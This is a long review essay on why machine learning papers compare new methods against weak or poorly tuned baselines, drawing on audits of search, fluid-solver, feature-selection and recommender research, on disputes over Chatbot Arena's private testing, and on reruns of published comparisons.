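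Lin attributes part of the difference between baselines to honest error. Published descriptions of old methods leave out dozens of small decisions, such as how to split text into words, so two systems that are both called BM25 can perform quite differently. He thinks effort explains more of the difference. A carefully tuned baseline only reduces the "amount of winning", so researchers tune it less rigorously, which he calls confirmation bias and explicitly not misconduct. Later he makes the stronger claim that this is what economists call a collective action problem. Researchers who hold themselves to a higher standard publish less for the same work, so comparing against weak baselines is rational for each of them as long as everybody else does it.

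These explanations are hard to reconcile. Confirmation bias affects researchers who believe they are being fair, while the collective action problem describes researchers who are unfair because they would lose by being fair. Lin's reruns are compatible with both, but he also offers historical evidence for the collective action explanation. Armstrong and colleagues had already reported in a 2009 audit that the field's baselines were weak, and by October 2018 the audit had about 700 downloads and more than 130 citations. Lin writes that researchers could plead ignorance ten years earlier, but no longer. Armstrong and colleagues had also built a website where anyone could upload results and compare them with the best on record, but it never caught on. If ignorance were the whole explanation, a famous warning and a free tool should have reduced the problem. Yet Lin also complains that new students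 can hardly believe anything existed before neural networks, which suggests that many people in a fast-growing field had never heard the warning.

He says that authors in natural language processing customarily copy the results table from the last paper that held the record and add a row for their own model, while authors in information retrieval choose which rivals to show. He doubts that choosing rivals this way would survive review at the main language-processing conference. Both communities want wins, so if he is right about the difference, hand-picked rivals also require reviewers who let authors choose them. Copying a table keeps the strongest published rival in view, but if that rival was poorly tuned, its low score is copied too. The LSTM that Melis, Dyer and Blunsom retuned, for example, had been losing in language modelling, which is part of natural language processing.

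### What Lin took back

A year later Lin published a second essay, *The Neural Hype, Justified!*, subtitled "a recantation", in which he called his first essay a rant and withdrew his "heretical beliefs". People sometimes cite the second essay as though the complaint about baselines no longer held.

Lin changed his mind because of BERT, a language model that Google released in October 2018. Google had trained it on large amounts of ordinary text so that others could adapt it to particular tasks with modest data. According to Keyaki (2022), a retrieval researcher who summarised the recantation for a Japanese computing magazine, Lin accepted that BERT and related models had improved search substantially, and he thanked Google for giving away the code and the trained models.

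Lin had tested this himself. In March 2019, Yang, Zhang and Lin applied BERT to documents sentence by sentence in *Simple Applications of BERT for Ad Hoc Document Retrieval*. With a simple combination of the sentence scores, BERT scored higher than the tuned BM25 and RM3 baselines that earlier neural models had failed to beat. To avoid testing repeatedly until something passed, they ran a significance test on only one configuration, and got a p-value below 10⁻⁷. They also noted that some published methods without neural networks scored higher than BERT.

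So Lin stopped doubting that neural networks could improve search without click data. The paper that persuaded him used the demanding baseline he had complained that others avoided. He still stood by his finding about the earlier models, however. He and an earlier team had tested his anecdotes more systematically in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (2019). In *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking*, a long survey written after he changed his mind, Lin, Nogueira and Yates (2020) still report that most neural rankers from before BERT could not beat well-tuned keyword search on limited data. They add that a second group of experiments, with more models and entirely different code, reached the same conclusion.

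This history also counters the worry that strict comparisons might end a promising approach early, since BERT beat the strong baseline within months of its release. Whether strict reviewing in 2016 or 2017 would have harmed the field is harder to say. Work on the neural rankers of those years prepared a generation of researchers to use BERT, but the breakthrough came from outside information retrieval and, by Lin's account, from a community with stricter habits of comparison.

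The episode slightly supports the reward explanation. If publication requires a win, an author can tune the old method and still publish when the new one is far better, but not when the two are roughly equal. Weak comparisons should therefore be most common where progress is slow, as it seemed to be in neural ranking before BERT. But ignorance of keyword search would have produced the same weak baselines in the same years, and a big enough improvement would have hidden that ignorance.

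### Remedies and the diagnoses behind them

Each essayist's proposals show what they think the cause is. Lipton and Steinhardt want reviewers to ask themselves, "Might I have accepted this paper if the authors had done a worse job?" They imagine two papers. One presents a simple idea that improves performance and reports two other ideas that didn't work. The other combines all three ideas without ablations and reports the same improvement. The first is more informative, and a reviewer who prefers the second rewards authors for hiding which ideas failed.

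The test applies to baselines too. A reviewer who would accept the customer-message paper with the old classifier untuned, but reject it with the old classifier tuned, punishes the better work. However, the reviewer sees only one version. A reviewer who receives the careful version can reward its honesty, but one who receives the careless version has no sign that a careful one was possible, unless they know the old classifier well. The test would therefore make tuning safer for authors but wouldn't help reviewers catch those who skip it.

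Sculley and colleagues recommend that authors tune their baselines as well as their own methods, and that they report at least one negative result. Karl and colleagues also want authors to describe what failed, and they cite a 2022 image-recognition challenge that invited entrants to share surprising failures. They note that the winners of such challenges can be candid because they are sure of publication. But they do not want reviewers to give credit for describing failures, because that would be unfair to authors with nothing interesting to report and might encourage "fake failures". An author who must report one negative result can pick a harmless one, on an unimportant dataset, and leave the main baseline as weak as before.

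Their more promising idea is a two-stage review, much like registered reports, in which an initial decision comes before reviewers see any results and a soundness check comes afterwards. If a tie with the baseline can no longer get the paper rejected, the author loses the main reason to fear a tuned baseline, and reviewers can ask for a stronger one while it is still easy to add. Competition may limit the benefit. Karl and colleagues cite an economic model by Bobtcheff and colleagues in which publishing negative results benefits both researchers and society, but only where the contest is not winner-takes-all. Sculley and colleagues had winner-takes-all competition in mind when they wrote about the fear of being scooped.

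Lin would rather have conference chairs enforce better baselines. They could announce that simple keyword models do not count as competitive baselines, add a question about comparisons to the review form, and have senior members verify the answers and compare papers with one another at the final meeting. If weak baselines are a collective action problem, a rule that binds everyone removes the penalty for being careful. If the cause is ignorance, the same rule would still help because authors would learn what to run, so its success would not show which diagnosis was correct.

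He also wanted a leaderboard that runs submitted code on hidden test data, and a research programme devoted to getting more out of known methods. He calculated that BM25 with RM3 would score 0.3020 with the best single setting for all topics and 0.4402 with the best setting for each topic, an upper bound that no real system would reach. Joking about novelty bias, he then suggested renaming the programme the "self-driving search engine", since nobody would find parameter tuning exciting under its own name.

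### Replies to the critics

Lipton and Steinhardt set out the main objections to their own essay. One came from several early readers, who compared research to stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, which estimates the direction of improvement from a small random sample of the data at each step. The estimates are noisy, but they take so little computation that the method usually reaches a good solution faster than one that uses all the data every time. By this analogy, a field that publishes quickly and sloppily might also learn faster.

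The comparison with stochastic gradient descent is weaker than it looks, at least for baselines. Stochastic gradient descent works because its errors largely cancel over many steps. Neglected baselines nearly always flatter the new method, so the errors they cause don't cancel, and a thousand papers that each overstate their gains add up to an exaggerated picture. The reply works better as a defence of speed in general. If somebody later reruns the important comparisons, most unimportant papers do no lasting harm, and time spent perfecting them would have been wasted.

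Lipton and Steinhardt's best counterexample to their own criticism is AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom. Its creators introduced several techniques at once without ablations, and later work found some of them unnecessary. Lipton and Steinhardt concede that the results were so significant, and the experiments took so much computation, that waiting for the ablations may not have been worth it. That is fair, but AlexNet did not neglect its baselines. It competed publicly against systems that rival teams had built and tuned themselves, so readers could be confident that it was far better than the alternatives, even if they could not tell which of its parts mattered. When a paper reports a one-point gain over a baseline its authors ran themselves, readers can't be confident that the method is better or tell which of its parts matter.

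Another objection is that high standards would keep out original ideas, which tend to be speculative, and slow the field down. Lipton and Steinhardt mention economics, where a single paper can take years to publish. Lin recalls that the language-modelling approach to search in the 1990s was not clearly better than BM25 at first, yet it gave researchers a new way of thinking about the problem. He would not object to neural papers presented as falling short of the best scores but offering insight. Lin therefore agrees that papers should not be required to beat the best scores, but the objection does not justify falsely claiming to have done so. If venues published original ideas that lost to strong baselines, researchers would have less need of weak ones.

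Finally, the field could divide the labour between people who invent methods and people who test them carefully. This could work well, since neutral testers have no method of their own to favour, but the field won't have such a system until venues reward testing. Karl and colleagues say that few researchers re-implement and benchmark old methods because doing so earns them so little, and Lin published his reruns as opinion.

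Hardt, who coined the "iron rule" of benchmarking, offers the strongest defence of competition itself. Thousands of machine learning researchers reuse the same test sets, which breaks textbook rules, and statisticians would expect the results to be worthless. Hardt argues that the results have held up surprisingly well, and his main example is ImageNet, the image dataset that made AlexNet famous. When other researchers built a new test set in the same way, the models' accuracy fell noticeably but their order stayed much the same, so the ranking was still informative even though the original scores were too high. On this view, chasing records has given the field a dependable way to decide which models are better, without much agreement on theory.

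This largely answers the fear that competition makes researchers overfit their test sets, but it is less reassuring about neglected baselines. A ranking covers only the models that people enter, as they enter them. If the old classifier is entered with default settings and scores 81%, it will probably rank below the new one again on a fresh test set, because new test data, like a rerun of the experiment, does not show what tuning would have gained. Replicated rankings of well-developed models are good evidence that the winners are good, but they don't measure how much of a winner's lead over an old method would remain after a week's work on the old method.

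Hardt's defence also depends on features that many papers lack. In an open competition like the Netflix Prize, a weak baseline is an opportunity for someone else to do better. In the papers Lin criticised, authors chose the competing methods, ran them and reported the results, and no one else could enter. Lin saw the same distinction. He disliked leaderboard chasing but thought a better leaderboard would reduce it by making false wins harder to claim.

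Lipton and Steinhardt answer the broader argument that one can't quarrel with success. They say that much of the present culture resulted from the field's success rather than causing it, and that several of the papers behind deep learning were careful studies of how to train networks. Random search for hyperparameters, now a standard way to tune a baseline, came from one of these papers. The field has had competition and careful experiments at the same time, so both sides can point to achievements, but neither can compare it with a similar field that lacked one of the two.

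## Counts of weak baselines in published papers

The essayists mostly chose their own examples, which may not be representative. Auditors reduce this problem by reading every paper that meets a stated condition and applying one rule for what makes a baseline weak. The earliest large audit in this debate predates the boom in neural networks. It comes from information retrieval, Lin's field, which has unusually good records to check papers against.

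### Search engines in 2009 and 2019

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) runs evaluations in which many teams search the same document collection for the same topics, and it publishes the scores. Readers of a later paper that uses one of these collections can check where its baseline would have ranked among the original entries.

In *Relative Significance is Insufficient* (2009), Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues collected 108 papers with retrieval scores from two leading conferences, covering 1998 to 2008 for one and 2004 to 2008 for the other. They recorded each paper's score before and after its proposed improvement. Many of the papers claimed significant gains, but scores showed no upward trend over the decade. Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues reported in *Improvements That Don't Add Up* (2009) that baselines were often below the median of the original TREC systems. Only three papers beat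 the best automatic entry on an ordinary document-search collection.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge the objection that the best entry in a large contest is partly a result of luck, but they reply that later researchers had years of hindsight that the entrants lacked. The objection also doesn't apply to the comparison with the median. On one task, finding key web pages on a topic, published scores did improve over the years, so their method could detect progress where it existed.

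Difficulty in obtaining a stronger system is a poor explanation for these weak baselines. Terrier, a search system that anyone could download, scored 0.248 on one of the collections, higher than all but four of the results published after its release in 2005. It is harder to rule out that researchers didn't know their baselines were weak, because most reported only their own experiments and may never have looked up the TREC scores. A paper's final score also depended more on its own baseline than on the year it appeared, which suggests that groups kept adding ideas to their existing systems out of habit rather than seeking out weak baselines. Armstrong and colleagues don't settle on a cause, but they criticise reviewers for readily accepting demonstrably weak results.

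Ten years later, Lin's essay prompted a second count. In *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*, Wei Yang, Kuang Lu, Peilin Yang and Lin searched eleven journals and conferences from 2005 to 2018 for papers with results on Robust04, the news collection Lin had used. They could extract average precision from 109 papers, and compared the best baseline in each with 0.258, the median score in the 2004 evaluation.

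In 36 papers (33%), the baseline scored below that median. In 65 papers (60%), even the best reported result was below the score of RM3, a query-expansion method, with default settings in Lin's software. Only six papers beat the best system of 2004, and the highest score was from 2009. Some of the papers were about speed or other goals, so a low score is not always a failing. The software is also newer than many of the papers, although RM3 dates from 2004.

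Weak baselines were slightly more common in neural papers (8 of 18) than in the others (28 of 91), but with so few neural papers, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The fashion for neural networks therefore can't be the main cause of weak baselines, since papers using older techniques had them too.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether gains over a weak baseline carry over to a strong one. They may not, because an idea can improve a poor system by supplying something that a good system already has. In that case, the gains from different papers don't add up when someone combines the ideas. Yang and colleagues added five neural models to a tuned RM3 baseline, and only one, DRMM, improved it significantly. It raised the score from 0.303 to 0.315, half the gain in DRMM's original paper, which had reported a rise from 0.255 to 0.279. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested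 only one toolkit's versions of these models.

Lin argued that nobody could claim ignorance ten years after the 2009 audit, and this would apply to the later papers in this count. But both audits include only published papers, so they can't show whether authors ran weak comparisons more often than reviewers selected them.

### Neural solvers for fluid equations

McGreivy and Hakim's audit goes further into causes. It covers partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as the speed of a fluid vary over space and time. Standard solvers can trade accuracy for speed, usually by using a coarser spatial grid. Many researchers train neural networks on a standard solver's output, hoping to get a good enough answer faster.

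McGreivy and Hakim started from authors they knew in the field, then followed citations and co-authors. They found 358 candidate articles, of which 82 used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared its speed with a standard solver. Of these, 76 claimed to beat the standard solver, 4 reported doing worse and 2 had similar or mixed results. They checked the main claim of each of the 76 winners against two rules:

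1. The article must compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time.
2. The standard solver must be an efficient one for that equation.

Sixty of the 76 articles (79%) broke at least one rule, two were doubtful, and 14 passed. McGreivy and Hakim gave articles the benefit of the doubt when they were unsure, so the count of 60 is, if anything, too low by their standards. Those standards depend on their own judgement of which solvers are efficient, although they published an explanation for every article. Articles that passed tended to claim smaller improvements. Several reported speedups of two to five times, while some that failed reported speedups of 100,000 times or more.

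They also reran ten of the articles with stronger baselines, mostly choosing highly cited work on simple problems. In seven, the standard method beat the neural one. One network that had seemed 1,000 times faster turned out to be 10 times slower. In the other three, the neural method kept an advantage, but in two of them that advantage fell from about 1,000 times to 7 times. They did not choose the ten at random, so the seven failures can't be used to estimate a failure rate for the field.

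McGreivy and Hakim attribute breaches of the first rule mostly to the many choices researchers make during a study, combined with a bias towards positive results. They say researchers often break the second rule because they lack the expertise described earlier, and numerical analysts rarely publish the benchmarks that would make up for it. They judged that 35 of the 60 articles broke only the first rule and 25 broke the second or both. If they are right, lack of expertise is not the main cause of most of the failures.

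An author can also follow the first rule by running the standard solver on a coarser grid, which takes less computing time than the run they already did. Computing time therefore can't explain why so many authors broke the rule. Lack of awareness could, since the solver that produced the training data is the obvious one to time, and an author may not think about the difference in accuracy. In three articles, however, the authors knew about a stronger baseline, because they compared their method with it in the body or appendix. They reported only a weaker one in the abstract, which is the part most people read.

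### Results that authors leave out

McGreivy and Hakim also looked for signs that authors or journals suppress negative results. In a random sample of articles on machine learning for such equations, 232 abstracts mentioned experimental results. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both positive and negative results, and none mentioned only negative results. Journals may be rejecting the failures. The methods may also really work, but the reruns make that explanation difficult to accept.

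McGreivy and Hakim also drew a random sample of 60 articles that used physics-informed neural networks (PINNs) on fluid equations. PINNs solve an equation by training a network to satisfy it, and specialists know that they are much slower than standard solvers at ordinary problems. Only seven of the articles reported the method's speed relative to standard solvers at all, and five did so in the abstract. By contrast, 61 of the 76 articles that claimed to outperform standard solvers said so in the abstract.

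All 60 PINN articles were published, so journals rejecting slow methods can't explain why their authors didn't mention speed. But the contrast is weaker than it looks. The group of 76 included only articles that compared speeds, so it left out fast methods whose authors never mentioned speed. PINN authors may also consider speed irrelevant, either because everyone knows the answer or because they value the method for something else. McGreivy and Hakim describe their findings as evidence of biased reporting, not proof.

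McGreivy and Hakim also read the articles closely and found more specific patterns. Some authors reported running times for only some equations, highlighted only the equation where their method did best, or measured performance in unusual ways that hid a poor result. These choices are hard to attribute to journals, because the authors made them within papers that were later published. McGreivy and Hakim blame both good intentions and perverse incentives. People who want machine learning to be useful to science are less interested in reporting where it isn't, and a weak baseline makes acceptance at a prestigious venue more likely. The audit doesn't separate the two motives, and changing the incentives would probably do less to address the well-intentioned one.

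### Win rates in feature selection

A medical dataset may record thousands of genes for each patient, most of them useless for predicting a disease. Feature selection means choosing which features, such as genes, to keep, and filter methods do this by scoring the features before anyone trains the final model. Ebiele, Bendechache and Brennan (2026), in *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation*, examined 28 prominent studies of such methods from 1994 to 2025. They chose the studies by hand, using earlier reviews and their own experience, and estimate that these are about half of all papers that introduced a new filter method.

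They calculated a win rate for each study, the percentage of its datasets on which the new method beat every baseline. They didn't classify the baselines as weak or strong. If a study reported several set-ups, they used the one most favourable to the new method. The average win rate was 78%, excluding three studies that gave no usable comparison.

| Period | Average datasets | Average baselines | Average win rate |
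|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s and 2000s | 3.4 | 2.6 | 100% |
| 2010s | 6.9 | 2.9 | 75.7% |
| 2020s | 11.0 | 7.7 | 68.5% |

Ten studies reported winning on every dataset, and none used more than four baselines. Ten others used five or more, and their average win rate was about 65%. Ebiele and colleagues fitted a regression in which the numbers of datasets, baselines and new methods explained 33% of the variation in win rates. With about 25 studies and three variables, the usual correction for overfitting reduces this to roughly 23%.

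Much of the decline is arithmetic, even though it looks as though authors with few baselines deliberately chose weak ones. A new method exactly as good as its rivals will beat two baselines on a third of the datasets and seven on an eighth, for the reason already given for repeated training runs. The win rate would therefore fall as baselines were added even if every author chose them at random. Ebiele and colleagues mention another innocent explanation, that improvements were easier to find when the field was young.

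The persistently high win rates are more surprising, because the average new method in the 2020s had seven or eight rivals and still beat all of them on two thirds of the datasets. Either these methods were real improvements, or researchers chose and tuned the rivals in ways that favoured their own methods. Ebiele and colleagues suspect the second, partly because comparisons run by independent authors give more mixed results. Feature selection has no standard baselines or leaderboard, so each author must choose rivals. Ebiele and colleagues remark that nobody can clearly call a given choice unethical, because there is always some reason for including one baseline and discarding another. This also makes a biased choice hard for readers to recognise.

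Only 6 of the 28 studies reported results for keeping all the features, the simplest alternative to selecting them. This omission is easier to judge because the baseline requires no expertise and usually little computing power, and every author in the area would know about it. Ebiele and colleagues also conclude that most new methods beat their rivals but can't beat the full set of features. Six studies are too few to support that conclusion, and in those six the new methods did at least as well as the full set on half or more of the datasets.

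Researchers have similar freedom in choosing datasets. Only four of the studies used nci9, a difficult cancer dataset on which the highest reported accuracy was 60%. Dropping it from one 2024 study would have raised the new method's average accuracy by 3.7 points, making the paper look better. The comparison with rival methods would have changed only by losing a dataset on which an older method won.

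Small evaluations are common elsewhere too. Liao, Taori and colleagues, in *Are We Learning Yet?* (2021), randomly sampled papers from four large conferences between 2016 and 2021 and found 103 that compared methods on benchmarks. More than 65% of those 103 used three datasets or fewer.

### Claims to the state of the art

Oh (2026), in *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, searched the abstracts of papers accepted at six major conferences from 2021 to 2025 for "state of the art" and its variants. The share of abstracts containing one of these terms ranged from 20% at the language-processing conference ACL in 2025 to 53% at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2021.

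These counts are a rough measure of SOTA chasing because they include abstracts that describe the failures of "state-of-the-art models" and miss those that claim the best performance in other words. Across the six conferences combined, the share of papers with a mention fell from 33% in 2021 to 29% in 2025, with large drops at CVPR and ACL. Since Oh left out rejected papers, his figures can't show whether claiming a record helps a paper get accepted.

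The main part of his paper concerns what such claims rest on. Authors usually call a method state of the art because it has the best average score over several tasks. Oh thinks that readers assume more than this, and he tests three of their assumptions for any pair of models:

- The lead is large enough to matter. The average difference between the models must exceed 0.2 standard deviations of the differences from task to task.
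- The leader wins consistently, which means on more than 60% of the tasks.
- The lead is stable. Reversing it must require removing more than 20% of the tasks.

Suppose a new model gains 6 points on one of ten datasets and loses half a point on each of the other nine. Its average is 0.15 points higher, so it would rank first. But it fails all three tests because it wins on only 10% of the datasets, leads by only 0.07 standard deviations, and falls behind if the dataset it gained on is removed.

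Oh applied the tests to ten public leaderboards covering language, vision, speech, video, tables and time series. He compared every pair among the top 20 models on each, or the top 14 where there were fewer than 20. Just over half of all pairs failed at least one test, with rates from 39% to 75% across leaderboards. On a well-known 57-subject exam for language models, failures were most common among the top ten, where claims to a record matter most. The failure rate on that exam was about the same with 7 subjects as with all 57.

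The results show that authors have room to choose datasets that favor a new model. If the order of two good models depends on which datasets go into the average, an author can often find a selection that puts the new one first without changing the baseline's settings. A failed test doesn't mean that anyone neglected a baseline, though. The models in these pairs are all strong, and a model that wins by large margins on a minority of tasks may be the better choice for some users.

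Oh doesn't explain why some leaderboards are more fragile than others, but he suggests why the language persists. He argues that the obstacle is institutional, because reporting a win rate needs no new experiments and statisticians have recommended better comparisons for twenty years. He thinks that authors who hedge are at a disadvantage in getting published, and that venues don't penalise exaggeration. He is right that extra work can't be the reason. His argument that ignorance isn't the reason is weaker, because specialists can know about advice for years before it reaches most authors. He also allows that readers and writers may read a plain statement of rank as a claim of superiority, without anybody intending it.

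### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Oh praises one leaderboard, Chatbot Arena, for publishing confidence intervals with its scores. There, people type a question, read answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings like those in chess. The press and the industry follow the ratings closely, so companies have strong commercial reasons to do well.

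Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined records of two million votes on 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they released. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. A rival that submits a single version is at roughly the same disadvantage as a baseline run only once. The confidence interval around the published score doesn't show how many other scores the company saw.

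The large companies also got more data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the questions and votes. A company can use this data to adapt its models to the site's users. In one experiment, training a model on more Arena data raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test built from Arena questions.

Several people who wrote the paper work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that Cohere's model was appearing less often than others.

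Arena, the organisation behind the site, disputed much of this. It said its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could test as many versions as capacity allowed. It added that it had helped Cohere test nine models in 2025, more than it had for companies such as OpenAI. Some of the nine may have been versions that Cohere launched for the study. Arena also objected to the experiment with training data, because the test had only 500 fixed questions and used a language model as judge instead of human voters.

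One disagreement is mostly about definitions. Arena complained that the paper put open models at 8.8% of the activity, and said the true figure was 40.9%. But the paper's 8.9% covers only fully open-source models. It counts models with public weights separately, at 29.7%, and the two add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's number.

The dispute over the size of the advantage is more serious. According to Arena, testing 50 versions would raise a model's score by about 11 points after 3,000 votes, far less than the 100 points that it attributes to a simulation in the paper. On the usual chess scale, an 11-point advantage means winning about 51.6% of the time against an otherwise equal opponent, and a 100-point advantage means winning 64%. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the organisers, explains that the simulation mixed luck in the votes with real differences between versions. The part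 of a score that comes from luck shrinks as new users vote. The organisers don't consider it an error to pick a version that people truly prefer, because they see helping companies find their best model as part of a benchmark's purpose.

They are right that fresh votes correct for luck. But fresh votes, like reruns, don't remove the advantage a company gained from having more tries than its rival, so the leaderboard can rank the released models fairly and still mislead people about which company has the better method. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, complained that Arena's first response had skipped this point. Arena has since promised that if a company tested more than ten versions at once, it will label the score provisional until the released model has collected 2,000 new votes. That would correct for luck but not for the unequal number of tries.

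Companies that test 27 versions have enough money, understand the scoring, and know which scores they are not publishing, so neither lack of money nor ignorance explains this case. Their motive is less certain, since a company that only wanted to release the best product would also test many versions. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score, which would remove the advantage whatever the motive.

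### Studies that the audits missed

Auditors tend to choose areas where they expect to find weak baselines. Lin suspected them in search before he helped count them, and McGreivy and Hakim chose a field whose solvers they knew well. Liao and colleagues reviewed 107 critical surveys from across machine learning and found the same failures in many areas, including baselines tuned less than the new method. This makes it unlikely that search and fluid dynamics are unusual. But people are more likely to write a critical survey of an area that seems to have a problem, so the 107 surveys don't show how common these failures are across machine learning.

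The audits also undercount neglected baselines. McGreivy and Hakim excluded articles with no standard solver as a baseline, and Yang and colleagues could detect an undertuned baseline only if it scored low by 2004 standards.

The lack of data on rejected and abandoned studies is a bigger gap, and it could change the conclusion about authors. Of the 76 articles on fluid equations that reported a win, 60 had weak baselines and 16 did not. Suppose that a weak baseline always produces a win and that journals publish only wins. If 30% of the new methods could beat a strong baseline, as three did in the ten reruns, then the 16 came from about 53 studies with sound comparisons, and 37 of those went unpublished. Weak baselines would then account for 53% of the studies that researchers ran, not 79%. If only 5% of the methods could beat a strong baseline, the share would be 16%, and most researchers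 would have made sound comparisons. The published articles would be the same in both cases, and none of the auditors had the unpublished studies.

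## Reruns of published comparisons and settings with different rewards

An audit can show that a paper's baseline scored below a known result. Several groups have rerun baselines to find out what they would have scored with more work, which an audit can't show. A few other studies bear more directly on why baselines are neglected, because they compare settings where the methods are similar but the rewards or the researchers' stake in the result differ.

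### Equal tuning for three language models

*On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) compared three designs for a neural network that predicts the next word of a text: the LSTM, which was the old standard; the recurrent highway network (RHN), which had recently set records; and NAS, which an automated search program had found. An automatic tuner chose the settings for all three, and each design got the same number of trainable parameters. The paper measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The figures below are for models with 24 to 28 million parameters on two standard text collections.

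| Design | Best earlier result, Penn Treebank | Retuned, Penn Treebank | Retuned, Wikitext-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

The LSTM went from last place to first. Melis and colleagues retrained their best models with new random starting values and estimated that a gap of 1.0 reflects a real difference, so the LSTM's lead over NAS on the Penn Treebank is small but probably not luck. On a third dataset, where the models predict characters instead of words, the three designs nearly tied.

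Retuning improved the LSTM by 10.7 points and the RHN by only 3.2. Melis and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't depend on rewards. They think the RHN's inventors had already tuned it more heavily, which they call "nearly unavoidable during model development".

The experiment also shows how much the common shortcut of reusing settings from another dataset can hurt results. A one-layer LSTM scored 76.3 on Wikitext-2 with settings chosen for the Penn Treebank and 65.9 with settings chosen for Wikitext-2. That difference is larger than the gap between any two of the designs. Earlier papers had reused Penn Treebank settings for their Wikitext-2 results. An author who does this only for the baseline can handicap it badly without meaning to.

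The tuner needed about 1,500 trials for one LSTM. A plain grid search over five values for each of the LSTM's six settings would need 15,625 (the paper gives nearly 8,000, apparently with the base and the exponent swapped). Most university groups could not have run either in 2017, so a lack of computing power is a serious explanation for weak baselines in language modelling.

### Neural recommenders against simple methods

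Cost explains much less in recommender systems. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (*Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, 2019) examined neural networks that rank suggestions for each user. To avoid selecting only weak papers, they searched four conference series from 2015 to 2018 for every relevant long paper and found 18. They could reproduce seven using the original code and data, and simple methods often beat six of those.

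Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019), in *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, extended the search to 26 papers and could reproduce 12. They kept each paper's datasets and measures and added a standard set of older methods. One recommends the most popular items to everybody, while nearest-neighbour methods recommend items that resemble the ones a user already likes, or that similar users like. They made 50 attempts to find good settings for each older method, but for nearly all the neural networks they kept the settings reported as best in the original papers. In eight of the 12 cases, nearest-neighbour methods or others about as simple beat the network. With linear models and matrix factorisation added, the older methods beat 11 of the networks. The remaining network was clearly better on only one dataset.

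Several networks still won on one very sparse dataset, and some might have improved with 50 new tries of their own. The rerun therefore doesn't prove that the older methods are better, but it does show that the published comparisons had not established that the new ones were.

Limited computing power is a poor excuse for neglecting most of these baselines. An influential network called NeuMF took four hours to train on a million film ratings. SLIM, a linear method from 2011, took four minutes on the same machine without its graphics processor, and gave better recommendations. At that speed, 50 training runs of SLIM take less time than one of NeuMF. Another network took almost five days to train, while a matrix factorisation method that beat it on every measure took four minutes. Computing time may matter more when the baseline is itself a neural network, and Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues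 suspect that it tempts authors to copy settings from earlier papers.

Researchers omit some baselines because they don't know about them. Two simple graph-based methods did very well in the reruns, but hardly anyone cites them, even though they appeared at leading venues. Ignorance cannot explain every omission, though. One paper tested its network on Epinions, a small dataset of product ratings, but didn't compare it with simply recommending the most popular products, a baseline that everyone in the field knows and that needs no tuning. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found that recommending the five most popular products to everybody included the right one 54% of the time, against 42% for the network.

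Other authors openly described their neglect of baselines in their papers. One paper used default settings for some baselines, another took settings from papers that had used different data, and a third fixed an important setting at the same value for every baseline. These authors presumably knew that settings matter, because they had chosen settings for their own networks. They seem to have expected no objection, and reviewers at major conferences accepted the papers.

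Weak baselines also spread when later researchers make sound comparisons. A 2017 network called CVAE beat an earlier network, CDL, and the rerun confirmed this. In one test, CVAE's top 50 suggestions contained 7.7% of the items a user wanted, against 5.4% for CDL and about 18% for a simple nearest-neighbour method. The comparison with CDL, a prominent neural method, was sound, but CDL was itself a weak baseline.

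Honest error is also visible in the released code. For seven of the 12 networks, the authors had chosen how long to train, or which stage of training to report, by looking at the test data. If they did the same for their baselines, the mistake would have raised both sets of scores.

### Automatic baselines for 36 studies

In October 2026, Ellington reported a version of this exercise that needs little human work. It covered 36 prediction tasks from deep learning papers published in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals between January 2024 and September 2026. The language model Claude Opus 5 wrote a program to do each task in place of the published network. The program could run for up to 30 minutes without a graphics processor and could not use pretrained models. Claude made five separate attempts at each task.

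Ellington scored the results by how much of the published gain they recovered:

strength = (automatic baseline − trivial predictor) / (published network − trivial predictor)

If a trivial predictor, such as one that always guesses the most common answer, gets 50%, the network gets 90% and the automatic baseline gets 88%, then the baseline beats the trivial predictor by 38 points and the network beats it by 40. The baseline's strength is therefore 38/40, or 95%.

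The median strength over the 36 tasks was 95.5%, and the mean was 85.7%. The typical automatic baseline matched or beat the published network on 12 tasks and recovered less than half of the gain on six. All six involved raw data, such as genetic sequences or the positions of atoms, but the baseline did well on other tasks with similar data.

The baselines were not always simple. Of the 157 programs that produced a score, 85 used gradient-boosted trees, a well-established method that combines many small decision trees, and 47 used a library for neural networks. The instructions for most tasks gave the published score, so Claude often knew what to aim for. It may also have seen some of the papers or datasets in training. In a separate test on nine tasks with redacted instructions, single attempts still averaged a strength of 88%.

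A high strength does not by itself show that anyone neglected a baseline, because the measure compares the automatic baseline with the published network, not with the baselines in the paper. Authors who reported that boosted trees came close to their network did not neglect that baseline. The study shows that a strong baseline now takes little work to build, which could help to test why authors skip baselines. If they skip them because of the work involved, neglect should fade as automatic tools spread. If they skip them because a strong baseline would weaken their paper, neglect should continue until reviewers or editors run the tools themselves.

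### Why reruns do not identify the cause

A rerun changes several things at once. Melis and colleagues had a powerful tuner, plenty of computing time, hindsight and no design of their own to defend, and any of these could have helped the LSTM. Its improvement is therefore consistent with every explanation for the earlier neglect, from researchers wanting their own designs to win to a lack of computing time.

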